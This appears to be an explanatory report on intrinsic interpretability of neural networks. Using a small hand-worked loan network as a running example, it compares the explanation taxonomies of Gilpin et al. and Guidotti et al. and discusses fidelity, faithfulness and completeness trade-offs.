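# Intrinsic interpretability of neural networks: the criteria, and the taxonomies of Gilpin et al. and Guidotti et al.

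## What makes a neural network hard to explain, and the terms used

In machine learning, a model is a rule for prediction that a computer has worked out from data, such as a rule for deciding on a loan from facts about the applicant. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model turns its inputs into outputs. Researchers call a model intrinsically interpretable if people can read the model itself and see why it produces each output. Other models need a post-hoc explanation, which is something added after training, such as a simpler model that imitates the original or a picture of the inputs that mattered most. Surveys and official guidance usually treat decision trees (chains of yes-or-no questions), lists of if-then rules and linear models (weighted sums of the inputs) as interpretable, and neural networks as the standard example of a model that is not.

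### A network worked by hand

A neural network is a function made of many simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies its incoming numbers by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the results together with a constant, and usually replaces the sum with zero if it is negative. Take a network that decides on loans from two inputs, income x1 and debt x2, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Between the inputs and the output sit two "hidden" units, h1 and h2:

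h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)

h2 = max(0, x2 − 0.5)

score = 2·h1 − h2

A score above 0.5 means approval. For an applicant with an income of 0.9 and a debt of 0.3, h1 is 0.6 and h2 is 0 because the debt is below 0.5. The score is 1.2, so the applicant gets the loan. For an applicant with an income of 0.95 and a debt of 0.65, h1 is 0.3 and h2 is 0.15. The score is 0.45, so the applicant doesn't get the loan.

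Every part of this network is easy to understand. The unit h1 measures how far income exceeds debt, and h2 measures how much of the debt lies above 0.5. With a little algebra, the whole policy reduces to two rules. If debt is at most 0.5, the network approves the loan exactly when income exceeds debt by more than 0.25. If debt is higher, it approves the loan exactly when income is more than one and a half times debt. Income is at most 1, so nobody with a debt of two-thirds or more can get a loan. Anyone who knows these rules can predict every decision, tell a refused applicant what would have changed the answer, and argue that the policy is bad.

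A neural network can be easy to follow. Lipton (2016) argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that an unwieldy rule list, a deep decision tree or a linear model with very many inputs could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

### What changes with size

The loan network has nine adjustable numbers, counting the constants, and three of them are zero. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) report in *Explaining Explanations* that ResNet, a popular network for classifying images, has about 50 million learned parameters (the weights and constants) and performs about 10 billion arithmetic operations per image. A person doing one operation a second without stopping would need more than three hundred years to check one classification. Language models are far larger. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot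 AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*), which would take almost ninety thousand years to read out at one a second.

The length of the calculation is only part of the difficulty. The hidden units of the loan network have meanings because somebody chose its weights to give them those meanings. In practice, developers fix a network's layout and use a training procedure to set the weights, adjusting them gradually until the outputs fit many examples. The basic procedure does not require a hidden unit to stand for anything people have a word for. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, observe that even scientists who know all the parameters of a deep network (one with many layers) do not understand its dynamics, because they cannot easily match the activity of its units to features they recognise in the data. The inputs may not help either, since the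 brightness of one pixel means little on its own, unlike income or debt. A person could therefore spend three hundred years completing the arithmetic for one photograph and still not know why the network's answer was "dog".

### Two senses of "black box"

"Black box" is the usual name for a predictor whose reasoning people cannot follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that the phrase covers both functions that are too complicated for any human to comprehend and functions that are proprietary. Her main example of a proprietary one is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again after release. Its owner keeps the formula secret, so outsiders know that it uses more than 130 factors but cannot say how hard it would be to follow.

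Kimi K3, by contrast, is public. Moonshot AI has published all its weights for anyone to download, but the model is still far too complex for a person to trace. Intrinsic interpretability depends only on complexity, so a secret three-line formula is fully interpretable once someone discloses it.

### Explanations, and what they are true to

Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, call a model globally interpretable when people can follow all the reasoning that leads to every possible outcome, and locally interpretable when they can understand only the reasons for a specific decision. The two-line loan policy is a global explanation, while the sum that led to the second applicant's refusal is a local one. Either kind can be intrinsic, meaning it comes from reading the model itself, or post-hoc, meaning it comes from something added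 later.

A common post-hoc method uses a surrogate model, a simpler model that developers train to imitate a black box so that people can read it instead. The first thing to check about a surrogate is its fidelity, the share of inputs on which it gives the same output as the black box. Guidotti and colleagues compute fidelity the same way as accuracy, but with the black box's outputs in place of the true answers.

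A surrogate can have high fidelity and still fail to explain some of the network's decisions. Suppose we replace the loan network with a single rule that approves applicants whenever their income exceeds their debt by more than 0.25. If applicants are spread evenly over all combinations of income and debt, the rule agrees with the network in 95 cases out of 96, a fidelity of about 99 per cent. But the rule leaves out h2, the penalty for heavy debt. An applicant with an income of 0.95 and a debt of 0.65 has a margin of 0.3, so the rule approves them, but the network refuses. The rule therefore cannot be used to explain the refusal to this applicant, who is the person most likely to ask for an explanation.

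Rudin gives a more troubling example, in which the surrogate could agree with the original almost everywhere. Most models that predict rearrest use age and criminal history, not race. Race is correlated with both in the data, so a surrogate built on race could imitate such a model fairly well, and its explanation to a defendant would be that the prediction came from being black. That explanation might summarize the outputs accurately, but it is false as an account of how the model calculated them.

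Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They describe systems in which an extra component, trained on human-written explanations, generates a text to accompany each decision. The text may persuade readers, but there is no guarantee that it has anything to do with how the model reached the decision.

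Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation can never be completely faithful, because an explanation that matched everything the model computes would be the model itself, and nobody would need the original. She concludes that people should build interpretable models, whose explanations are faithful because they are the model. Jacovi and Goldberg agree that an approximation must lose something, but they want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness and decide how much is enough for a given use. They also argue that researchers must verify any claim that a model is "inherently interpretable", including claims about the models Rudin prefers, with the same tests they apply to post-hoc methods. Those tests are still unsettled. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers cannot observe a language model's decision process directly and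 rely on proxies with differing assumptions, so verdicts on faithfulness can vary with the task and the model.

### A vocabulary without agreement

Researchers use the terms inconsistently. Lipton complained in 2016 that "interpretability" had no formal technical meaning, and Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, still finds that some authors distinguish interpretability from explainability while others use the two interchangeably. In medicine, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) lists "transparency" as a third term in inconsistent use. In interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 7 of 15 people from industry and academia treated "explainable" and "interpretable" as interchangeable.

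Formal definitions are also scarce. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to answer yes-or-no questions about 617 papers on explainability from the three main machine-learning conferences of 2023 and 2024. Only 11 per cent of the papers formally defined what an explanation was supposed to achieve. The figure is approximate, since the model's answers matched the researchers' own in 88 per cent of a sample of only 25, but with an error of that size, papers with a formal definition would still be a minority.

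Official bodies define explainability and interpretability in opposite ways. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards agency's risk framework, uses "explainability" for how a system made a decision and "interpretability" for why. In *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper for bank supervisors, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) reverse these definitions and note that they differ from NIST's.

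Papers can define the same terms differently even when one cites the other. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite Gilpin and colleagues on how interpretability and explainability are related, but say that inherently interpretable models are explainable while the reverse is not true. Gilpin and colleagues wrote the opposite, that explainable models are interpretable by default while the reverse does not always hold. Both positions are logically consistent because the two groups mean different things by explainability. For Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, a model is explainable if somebody can account for its outputs, if need be from outside, which is a weaker requirement than understanding how it works. For Gilpin and colleagues, explainability is a stronger requirement than interpretability, because an explainable system must also be complete enough for people to question and audit it.

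From here on, "intrinsic interpretability" means that people can understand a model from its own structure, without a second model or later analysis. A "post-hoc explanation" is an account of a model or of one of its outputs that comes from something added after training. "Transparent" appears only where an author uses it as a technical term, and "understandable" has its everyday sense. Some philosophers hold that one can explain a thing without making it understandable, so this report uses the neutral word "explicable" where the meaning of explanation is in dispute.

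### Why it matters which models qualify

People who decide about credit, treatment or bail get advice that depends on how models are classified. Rudin urges them to stop explaining black boxes and use interpretable models instead. Moshkovitz and colleagues also report that interpretable models are preferable where feasible, but say nobody knows how to build a large language model that is interpretable by design.

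The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data-protection law in the UK, similarly tells organisations to prioritise interpretable models and avoid black boxes when they process social or demographic data. It adds that the standards for justifying lending decisions largely require fully transparent systems. This advice appears in *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information*, part of *Explaining decisions made with AI* by the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute. The full guidance has been under review since a new data law took effect in June 2025.

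The value of such advice depends on the test for what counts as interpretable, and the ICO's test is based largely on a technique's family. Its table lists eleven techniques as broadly interpretable, including linear regression, decision trees and rule lists, and four as broadly black boxes, including artificial neural networks. The ICO acknowledges that regressions and trees can stop being interpretable when they have too many inputs, but it makes no similar exception for networks with very few. A lender who followed the table would class the loan network above as a black box, even though its entire policy can be written as a two-line rule list, which the table would class as interpretable.

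A better classification needs stated criteria, and two surveys from 2018 are still the usual sources for them. Gilpin and five co-authors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology concentrated on deep networks and classified explanations by what they explain. Guidotti and five co-authors, from the University of Pisa and an institute of Italy's National Research Council, covered all kinds of black boxes and classified methods mainly by the problem each one solves.

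## How Gilpin and colleagues classify explanations of networks

Gilpin and colleagues evaluate explanations by their interpretability and completeness, and sort them into three classes by the question they answer. The scheme applies to explanations of a network, so it deals only indirectly with networks that people can understand without an explanation.

### The two measures

In this scheme, an explanation is interpretable if it describes the inside of a system in a way that people can understand. This depends on the reader, because the description must be simple enough for them and use words that are meaningful to them. An explanation is complete if it accurately describes how the system operates, and it is more complete if it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations.

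The loan network from the previous section has explanations at several levels of completeness. Suppose again that applicants are spread evenly across all combinations of income and debt. "It refuses everybody" is about the simplest explanation possible, and it predicts 73 per cent of the decisions correctly. The single rule that approves anyone whose income exceeds their debt by more than 0.25 predicts 99 per cent of them. The two-rule policy predicts all of them and is still short enough to remember.

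These percentages depend on who applies. Among applicants with incomes above 0.9 and debts between 0.6 and 0.75, the single rule is wrong in four cases out of nine. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) proves in general that a modest shift in the mix of inputs, towards rare cases that a simplified model gets wrong, can expose that model's errors while the original model performs as well as before. A completeness score therefore means little without a list of the situations it covers.

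Gilpin and colleagues point out that anyone with access to a neural network can always give a perfectly complete explanation of it by printing all its parameters and operations. At 500 numbers to a page, ResNet's 50 million parameters would fill 100,000 pages, and a reader would still have to do the ten billion operations for each photograph. Kimi K3's parameters would fill more than five billion pages.

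The printout fits the definition of completeness oddly, because nobody could anticipate anything from it except by running the network, by hand or on a computer. Completeness seems to cover whatever follows from a description, whether or not a person could work it out. Human limits seem to belong to the other measure, interpretability.

### Judging explanations along a curve

Gilpin and colleagues say it is difficult to achieve both qualities at once, because the most accurate explanations are hard to read and the most readable ones often have little predictive power. In practice, the field has mostly favoured readability. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, the philosopher Zerilli writes that the opacity of deep networks has forced the field to put interpretability ahead of completeness.

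Gilpin and colleagues repeat Bernease Herman's warning that people who rate explanations are strongly biased towards simple ones, so researchers who rely on such ratings may build persuasive systems instead of transparent ones. They consider it unethical to win trust with a simplified description if users cannot understand its limitations, and worse if somebody has optimised the description to hide undesirable features of the system.

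Their remedy is to let people ask for more detail, which makes the explanation somewhat harder to read. They want researchers to judge an explanation method by its whole curve, from maximum interpretability to maximum completeness, rather than by a single point on it. In the loan network example, an evaluator who looked only at the single rule would see 99 per cent and probably stop there, missing the penalty for heavy debt that a second rule would add.

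The two measures also account for their claim that explainable models are interpretable by default but not the reverse. The explanation "It refuses everybody" is interpretable but not complete enough to withstand questions or an audit.

### Whether anyone can prove the trade-off

The 2018 survey does not prove that interpretability and completeness must conflict. Gilpin's later lecture slides, *Explaining Explanations in AI*, list whether there is a provable trade-off as an open question. Two more recent papers contain a partial answer.

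Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, measures the complexity of a model or an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that computes it. Rao then finds the smallest error an explanation can have at each permitted length. This defines a precise curve of error against length, which can only fall or stay level as the permitted length grows. Rao's main theorem is that any explanation significantly simpler than the model must differ from it on at least one input. If a much shorter program matched the model on every input, it would itself compute the model, so the model's complexity could be no greater than that program's length.

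The theorem does not rule out an exact explanation much smaller than the network as printed, because the comparison is with the shortest program that does the same job. The loan network's nine parameters, for example, reduce to two rules with no error. A large network might also have a short equivalent, but the theorem does not establish whether a particular network does, since no general procedure can calculate the length of the shortest program. A difference between the explanation and the network on one input out of billions may also be harmless.

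Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that a model's prediction error plus the length of a completely accurate explanation is at least the complexity of the right output given the input, apart from minor terms. If the task is complex and the model is good at it, the explanation must therefore be long, and people cannot take in a very long explanation. Suzuki and Wang conclude that regulators should assume explanations will always be incomplete.

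The result matters most for systems with long outputs, such as pages of text. For a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories, about ten bits are enough to name any answer, so the bound on the length of an explanation is tiny and the theorem does not exclude a short and complete one. The theorem also does not cover explanations that are nearly complete, which Suzuki and Wang leave for future work. For image classifiers like ResNet, the trade-off remains an empirical observation.

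### Three classes of explanation

Gilpin and colleagues compare two of their classes to ways of examining an ordinary program. Explaining a network's processing is like following a program's steps as it runs, and explaining its representation is like inspecting the data the program stores. The third class consists of explanation-producing networks, which are built to make their own behaviour easier to interpret.

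*Explaining Explanations to Society* (Gilpin, Testart and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up to the survey, lists the questions that each class of explanation leaves unanswered. The table combines these questions with the evaluations the original survey recommends.

| Class | Question it answers | Questions it leaves open | Recommended evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing | Why does this input lead to this output? | Why did these inputs matter most? How could the output change? | Completeness compared with the model, or on a substitute task |
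| Representation | What information does the network contain? | Why does it matter for the outputs? How did the network learn it? | Completeness on a substitute task; detecting biases |
| Explanation-producing | How can the network explain a given output? | What information contributed to the output? How could the network give a different one? | Human evaluation; detecting biases |

A substitute task is one with a measurable answer that stands in for explaining the decision itself.

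### Explaining the processing

Some processing methods replace the network with a surrogate, which Gilpin and colleagues call a proxy model. Their main example is LIME, which makes many small changes to one input, records the network's outputs, and fits a weighted sum to the results. The refused loan applicant had an income of 0.95 and a debt of 0.65. If the changes to these values were small enough, LIME would recover the formula 2·income − 3·debt + 0.5, in which debt counts one and a half times as much as income. For the approved applicant, with an income of 0.9 and a debt of 0.3, it would find 2·income − 2·debt, in which the two count equally. Each formula is correct for inputs close to the applicant it was fitted around.

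The refused applicant can also use the formula to work out that cutting the debt by 0.02 would be enough for approval. The 2019 follow-up lists "how could the output be changed?" among the questions that processing methods cannot answer. This is too strict, because a good local surrogate can suggest an answer, at least for small changes.

Other methods turn the network into a decision tree or a set of rules. DeepRED builds trees from networks with any number of hidden layers. The trees can match the network closely, but they can be very large, and building them takes a lot of time and memory. Rule extraction comes in two forms. Decompositional methods find rules that imitate each unit, then merge them into rules about the inputs. Pedagogical methods ignore the units and find rules that connect inputs directly to outputs.

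Salience maps highlight the parts of an input that influenced the output. One way to make them is to cover different parts of an image in turn and see how the output changes. A faster way is to calculate from the weights how sensitive the output is to each pixel.

Surrogates are the easiest explanations to evaluate, because researchers can measure both sides of the trade-off by testing a surrogate's fidelity and counting its terms. Gilpin and colleagues recommend measuring completeness close to the input being explained, since a network that is too complex to explain as a whole may still behave simply around one case. Salience maps don't predict outputs, so researchers test them on a substitute task. The researchers cover each portion of an image in turn, which is slow but reliable, and check whether the map highlights the portions that changed the output most when covered.

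The methods in this class reveal less about a network's processing than the name of the class suggests. Gilpin and colleagues compare an explanation of processing to a trace of a running program, but later in the same paper they concede that these methods are emulations that do not represent the underlying decision process. Pedagogical rule extraction does not examine the processing at all.

### Explaining the representation

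A network performs too many operations to follow, but its data passes through far fewer stages. ResNet has about 100 layers, each computing 64 to 2,048 channels of information per pixel. Methods in this class try to find out what these stages contain by studying layers, units or vectors.

Researchers study a layer by testing whether its output is useful for other tasks. In one experiment that Gilpin and colleagues describe, a simple classifier could tell bird species apart using the output of an inner layer from a network trained on everyday objects, so the layer must have contained information that distinguishes the species. Researchers study a single unit by looking for the images that activate it most, or by using network dissection, which measures how well the unit locates objects, textures and other things that people have labelled in a set of pictures. They also study vectors, which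 are combinations of units. Concept activation vectors, for example, align with a concept people recognise.

A network can contain a concept without using it. Gilpin and colleagues describe a way to test whether concept activation vectors identify the concepts a network uses. Researchers trained several versions of a network on images with a class name written across them, and varied how often the name was correct. Separate tests showed whether each version relied on the writing or the picture. The vector for writing should be highly active in the versions that relied on the writing and barely active in the others. This evaluation is strong because the researchers know the right answer in advance.

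Gilpin labels the role of individual units "complete, not interpretable" in the lecture slides, which seems inconsistent with the survey's definition. Someone who knows only that the unit h2 in the loan network measures debt above 0.5 cannot predict a decision without also knowing h2's weight in the score and what h1 does.

### Networks that produce explanations

Gilpin and colleagues include three kinds of network in this class. Attention networks calculate weights that control how much of each input or internal feature reaches other parts of the network. Networks with disentangled representations have a training objective that encourages each internal dimension to represent one meaningful factor, independent of the rest. For example, some image classifiers are trained with an extra loss term that pushes each unit to detect one coherent kind of patch rather than a mixture of patterns. Networks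 of the third kind are trained on human-written explanations to produce a "because" sentence along with each answer.

This class is the closest in the scheme to intrinsic interpretability, because the explanations come from how its members are designed, and many researchers would call it intrinsic. Søgaard (2021), in *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks*, reviewed ten other taxonomies and reports that most of them contrast intrinsic methods, in which a model outputs explanations jointly with its answers, with methods that derive explanations afterwards. Søgaard considers the contrast hard to maintain. For instance, researchers often train a small classifier to read information off a network's layers. If they train it during the last round of the network's own training, it is unclear whether the method counts as intrinsic.

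A network can output an explanation and still be impossible to read. Gilpin and colleagues concede that nobody trains attention units to produce explanations that people can read. The units show which information passes through, but not what the network then does with it, so Gilpin's slides class attention as "interpretable, not complete". Experiments are needed to determine whether attention weights identify the inputs that mattered.

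Written explanations can reveal even less about how a system reached its decision. Gilpin and colleagues describe a system by Park and colleagues that answers questions about pictures and gives its reasons both in words and by pointing to part of the image. People rated these explanations well for quality and trust, but the system generates them after it has made its decision, based on that decision. The written explanation doesn't show any of the computation that produced the answer, even though both came from the same system.

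Disentangled representations have a better claim to intrinsic interpretability, because they change the internal features the network uses to compute its output. If each unit represents one factor, people can begin to interpret the model itself. They still need to understand how later layers combine the units, and the evidence that units represent the intended factors comes largely from artificial data. Gilpin and colleagues suggest testing whether such networks recover the known underlying factors of synthetic datasets. The same test is not available for photographs and medical records, which do not come with a list of factors to check against.

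### Judging the system and its explanation together

Explanations that a system produces itself are harder to evaluate than surrogates because, as Gilpin and colleagues acknowledge, any judgement of the explanation is also a judgement of the system. Suppose a lender's network writes a reason for each refusal, and gives an applicant's postcode as the reason. If the network did decide by postcode, the explanation is good but the system is bad. If it decided by income and debt, only the explanation is at fault. It would be worse if the network decided by postcode but wrote that the applicant's debt was too high for their income, because everybody who read that would find it reasonable.

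In their 2019 follow-up, Gilpin and colleagues write that explanation-producing systems come close to answering why a model produced an output, but that their explanations may be neither complete nor true to the model.

The evaluations that Gilpin and colleagues recommend only partly address this problem. For processing and representation methods, they recommend some measure of completeness. For explanation-producing networks, they recommend bias detection and human evaluation, which Herman warned about. They do mention a more demanding form of human evaluation, in which people use the explanations to predict what the model will do. But they mainly suggest comparing a network's attention with human attention and its sentences with sentences that people wrote. Both comparisons give better scores to explanations that resemble human ones. Bias detection is more useful here. A researcher could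 train one lending network to rely on postcodes and another to ignore them, then check whether their written reasons differ accordingly.

### The missing class

The scheme has no class for a network that people can understand without any explanation. The loan network doesn't produce explanations, and nobody needs a surrogate for it. Its printout is nine numbers long, so the perfectly complete explanation is also interpretable. In the survey's own vocabulary, intrinsic interpretability could reasonably be defined as having a complete explanation that is also interpretable, but Gilpin and colleagues don't define it this way. Their wording even suggests otherwise, since they write that an interpretable system must produce simple enough descriptions.

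They come closest in a remark about pruning, the removal of parts of a network. Research on pruning had shown that large networks contain small subnetworks that are well suited to training, and Gilpin and colleagues note that these smaller networks may be more understandable. But they place this remark under the role of individual units, as a step towards explaining a large network, and do not discuss using the small network instead.

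The omission is partly a matter of scope. Gilpin and colleagues set out to review explanations of deep networks, and few people in 2018 would have expected to understand a deep network unaided. They also knew that Guidotti and colleagues' survey covered readable models, and their summary of it lists the design of "transparent boxes" as one of four groups of methods.

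## How Guidotti and colleagues classify explanations and models

Guidotti and colleagues have a class for models that people can read unaided, which they call transparent boxes. They sort methods by which of four problems each one solves. Three of these problems begin with a finished black box, and neural networks appear only in those three. The survey exists as a preprint and as a revised article, which *ACM Computing Surveys* published in August 2018. The preprint has fuller notation, while the article covers more methods and corrects several statements about what makes a model interpretable.

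### Reverse engineering and design

At the top level, Guidotti and colleagues separate reverse engineering from design. In reverse engineering, an analyst reconstructs an explanation for the decisions of a finished black box. In design, a developer uses training records to build an interpretable model together with its explanations. In the journal article, they note that the literature also calls reverse engineering "post hoc" interpretability, so the split is close to the one between post-hoc explanation and intrinsic interpretability.

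In reverse engineering, the analyst usually sends the black box a set of inputs, records its outputs, and trains a readable model on the resulting pairs. The analyst rarely has the original training data but can often generate as many new examples as the method needs. An ordinary decision tree learner has little data left for the lowest splits, because every split divides the remaining records. Trepan, a 1996 method that builds a decision tree from a neural network, avoids this shortage by getting the network's outputs for new inputs at each split.

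Some analysts have only a fixed set of the black box's past decisions and cannot get more from it, or do not know every feature it uses. Guidotti and colleagues do not cover either case because they found too little literature on them. They also warn that a change to an image that no person would notice can make a deep network give a different label. In theory, methods for images and text should therefore not rely on completely random changes to create inputs, although some do in practice.

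The same learning algorithm can be used for both reverse engineering and design. If a lender trains a decision tree on past applicants, labelled by whether each one repaid, the tree is a transparent box. If the lender labels the same applicants with a network's answers instead, the tree is a surrogate for the network. The two trees could be identical, but the lender would use the first to make loan decisions and the second to explain decisions made with the network. Guidotti and colleagues give the example of REFNE, which extracts rules from groups of networks but can also learn rules directly as a transparent design.

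The same group in Pisa divided explanations differently in *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018). There, "explanation by design" means developing a model together with its explanation, and it includes readable classifiers that imitate a black box. "Black box explanation" means reconstructing an explanation for a black box that somebody else designed, which the group considers harder. A developer who trained a network and supplied a surrogate with it would be explaining by design under this scheme, but reverse engineering under the survey's. The survey's distinction is better for intrinsic interpretability, because the network that makes the decisions is equally hard to read whoever built the surrogate.

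### The four problems

In the preprint, Guidotti and colleagues write b for a black box predictor, D for a dataset of records with their outcomes, and c for a comprehensible predictor. The letter f stands for whatever method a researcher uses to get from the black box to something people can read. The Greek letter ε stands for an "explanator", which derives an explanation from a comprehensible predictor. The four problems are then:

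Model explanation: f(b, D) = c_g, with ε_g(c_g) = E

Outcome explanation: f(b, D) = c_l, with ε_l(b, c_l, x) = e

Inspection: f(b, D) = v

Transparent box design: L_c(D) = c

Model explanation means finding a global predictor, c_g, that imitates the black box, b, and from which people can derive a set of explanations, E, covering the whole logic of b. For the loan network, c_g could be a decision tree trained on the network's answers, and E could be the tree itself. The explanator can also condense the tree, for example into a ranking of features by importance. The definition sets no minimum for how closely c_g must imitate b. In *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems*, the Pisa group writes that global rule models trained on a black box's decisions are often either too crude to be accurate or too complex to read.

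Outcome explanation covers a single record, x. The researcher finds a local predictor, c_l, and derives an explanation, e, from it. To explain why the loan network refused the applicant with an income of 0.95 and a debt of 0.65, a researcher could fit a small tree to the network's decisions on similar applicants and follow this applicant's path through it. The path might be "debt of at least 0.64 and income of at most 0.96, so refuse". That rule is correct for everybody it covers, but it does not cover most applicants.

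Inspection produces a representation, v, of how the black box behaves, usually a picture, without using a comprehensible predictor. An analyst could hold the applicant's income at 0.95 and plot the loan network's score against debt. The score falls by two points per point of debt up to 0.5, then by three points per point until debt passes income. It crosses the approval threshold at a debt of about 0.63. The bend at 0.5 shows the extra penalty for heavy debt, but the analyst would need more plots to learn how that debt level of 0.63 changes with income. Inspection also includes looking inside a network, for example by searching for the images that activate a unit most.

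In transparent box design, L_c is a learner that takes training data and returns a comprehensible predictor. The formula omits the black box b because there is nothing to imitate. Guidotti and colleagues' example is a decision tree learner, where the tree is the global explanation and the path that a record follows is the local one. This is the survey's version of intrinsic interpretability, but it is more permissive because the predictor needs to be only locally or globally interpretable. A model therefore qualifies if people can get a reason for each decision from it, even if nobody can understand the whole model.

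Guidotti and colleagues revised the formulas for the journal. For model explanation and inspection, f now takes the black box and a set of records X, with or without their true outcomes. The true outcomes aren't needed to imitate the black box, which labels the records itself, but they are needed to check whether the imitation predicts well. The explanator for a single outcome changes from ε_l(b, c_l, x) to ε_l(c_l, x), so it now uses the black box only through the local predictor c_l. If the local predictor is wrong about the black box, the explanation will be wrong too, and nothing in this last step would reveal the mistake.

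### Accuracy and fidelity

Guidotti and colleagues judge a comprehensible predictor by its accuracy and its fidelity to the black box. Accuracy is the share of test records on which the predictor gives the true answer. Suppose a lender tests a black box and its surrogate on ten past loans, each either repaid or not.

| Loan records | Black box | Surrogate | Same answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | Right | Right | Yes |
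| 9 | Right | Wrong | No |
| 10 | Wrong | Wrong | Yes |

The black box has an accuracy of 90 per cent and the surrogate 80 per cent. The surrogate's fidelity is 90 per cent, because it agrees with the black box on every record except the ninth.

The tenth record lowers the surrogate's accuracy but raises its fidelity. Perhaps both models approved a borrower who later defaulted. If the surrogate had rejected this borrower, it would have been right, but anyone using it as an explanation would have missed one of the black box's mistakes.

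Fidelity alone does not determine how accurate a surrogate is. If the only disagreement had been on the tenth record instead of the ninth, fidelity would still be 90 per cent, but the surrogate would have been right about all ten loans. In general, the two models' accuracies can differ by at most the share of records on which they disagree, here 10 percentage points.

A transparent box can be scored for accuracy but not for fidelity, because it has no black box to match. A lender choosing between a decision tree and a network can compare their accuracies directly. If a vendor quotes a fidelity score for a readable model, the lender should ask which model makes the decisions.

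### What counts as comprehensible

All of these definitions except the one for inspection depend on the word "comprehensible". In the preprint, Guidotti and colleagues call a predictor comprehensible if a global or local explanation of it is available and humans can understand that explanation. In the journal article they add that people must be able to give the predictor's internal processing a symbolic interpretation. Neither definition includes a way to check whether a particular model is comprehensible. The same six researchers acknowledged this gap in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018), where they defined an explanation as a member of a "human-interpretable domain" and then wrote that they still had to specify the domain.

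To fill the gap, Guidotti and colleagues list a small set of models that they say the field recognises as interpretable, namely decision trees, rules and linear models. They cite three earlier works, one of which is an empirical comparison of decision tables, trees and rules. That comparison provides some evidence for the list, but it did not include neural networks.

The listed models differ in how people read them. In a decision tree, every record ends at exactly one leaf, and the path to that leaf can be written as an if-then rule. In an unordered set of rules, two rules can apply to the same record and give different answers. An ordered list avoids this by using the first rule that applies, but people then have to read the rules above a given rule to interpret it. In a linear model, people look at the sign and size of each feature's contribution. In the journal article, Guidotti and colleagues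 add that a linear model that fits the data badly may use spurious features that are very hard to interpret.

Some models on the list are also very simple neural networks. Guidotti and colleagues describe m-of-n rules, such as "approve if at least three of these five conditions hold". A single network unit can compute this rule exactly. Each condition enters as 1 or 0, every weight is 1, and the constant is −2.5, so the total is positive whenever three or more conditions hold. A linear classifier is likewise a network without hidden units. The loan network is excluded from the list only because it has two hidden units.

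#### Size as a stand-in for complexity

Guidotti and colleagues say that researchers give very little attention to a model's complexity and generally estimate it from the model's size. For a decision tree they use its depth, and for a linear model the number of non-zero weights. For a rule they use its length, meaning the number of conditions in its "if" part. For a list of rules they typically add up all the conditions.

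The total can be misleading for an ordered list, because different records need different numbers of rules. The loan network's policy makes a short example:

1. If debt is at most 0.5 and income exceeds debt by more than 0.25, approve.
2. If debt is above 0.5 and income is more than one and a half times debt, approve.
3. Otherwise, refuse.

The list contains four conditions. If applicants are spread evenly over all combinations of income and debt, a quarter of them stop at the first rule after two conditions and the rest need all four, for an average of 3.5. Guidotti and colleagues consider this average a fairer measure for ordered lists, but they point out that it measures the explanations people get from the list, not the complexity of the list itself.

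Guidotti and colleagues set no limit on these measures beyond which a model stops being interpretable. In the journal article, but not in the preprint, they add that all these techniques are interpretable only at "human-reasonable sizes". A linear model with many features can overwhelm its reader, and a very large set of rules may be unmanageable even if it captures a black box perfectly. The nearest they come to defining a reasonable size is in describing other people's methods, one of which cuts its trees to a "human understandable" depth of 6 to 11 nodes, while another limits its model to about ten regions. A full tree with 11 tests on every path has 2,048 leaves, so a model can meet that depth limit and still be far too large to take in.

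Researchers could use similar measures for networks. The loan network has five non-zero weights, and a linear model with five non-zero weights would count as very small. The two counts are not fully comparable, because a hidden unit that switches off below a threshold is harder to follow than a plain sum. However, tree depth and rule length are not fully comparable either, and the survey treats each as an acceptable approximation for its own kind of model.

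#### The user's time and expertise

Guidotti and colleagues say that interpretability depends on the user's available time and expertise as well as the model's size. Someone who has to act before an imminent disaster needs a simple explanation, while a loan officer may prefer a longer, more exhaustive one. Specialists in a field may prefer a larger, more sophisticated model to a small one.

Guidotti and colleagues found that only three of the works they cite took the user's expertise into account. In the preprint, they wrote that no one had run real experiments on how long people need to understand an explanation. In the journal version, they corrected this to "only few" and cited two works, both on rule-based models. They reach nearly the same conclusion in both versions, that researchers have not agreed on what an explanation is and that no work seriously attempts to quantify how comprehensible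 an explanation is to people.

The survey's definitions are about what humans can understand, but the evidence it reports is mostly about the size of models from families that researchers already considered understandable.

### What the summary tables contain

Guidotti and colleagues sort every method by four features: the problem it addresses, the type of explanator it uses, the type of black box it opens, and the type of data the black box takes as input. The preprint and the journal article each list eight types of explanator, including decision trees, rules, feature importance and saliency masks (salience maps). The preprint puts all the methods in one table, and the journal article has a table for each problem.

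| Problem | Entries in preprint | Of these, for networks | Entries in journal | Of these, for networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model explanation | 22 | 8 | 25 | 8 |
| Outcome explanation | 7 | 5 | 22 | 13 |
| Inspection | 13 | 6 | 20 | 12 |
| Transparent box design | 12 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

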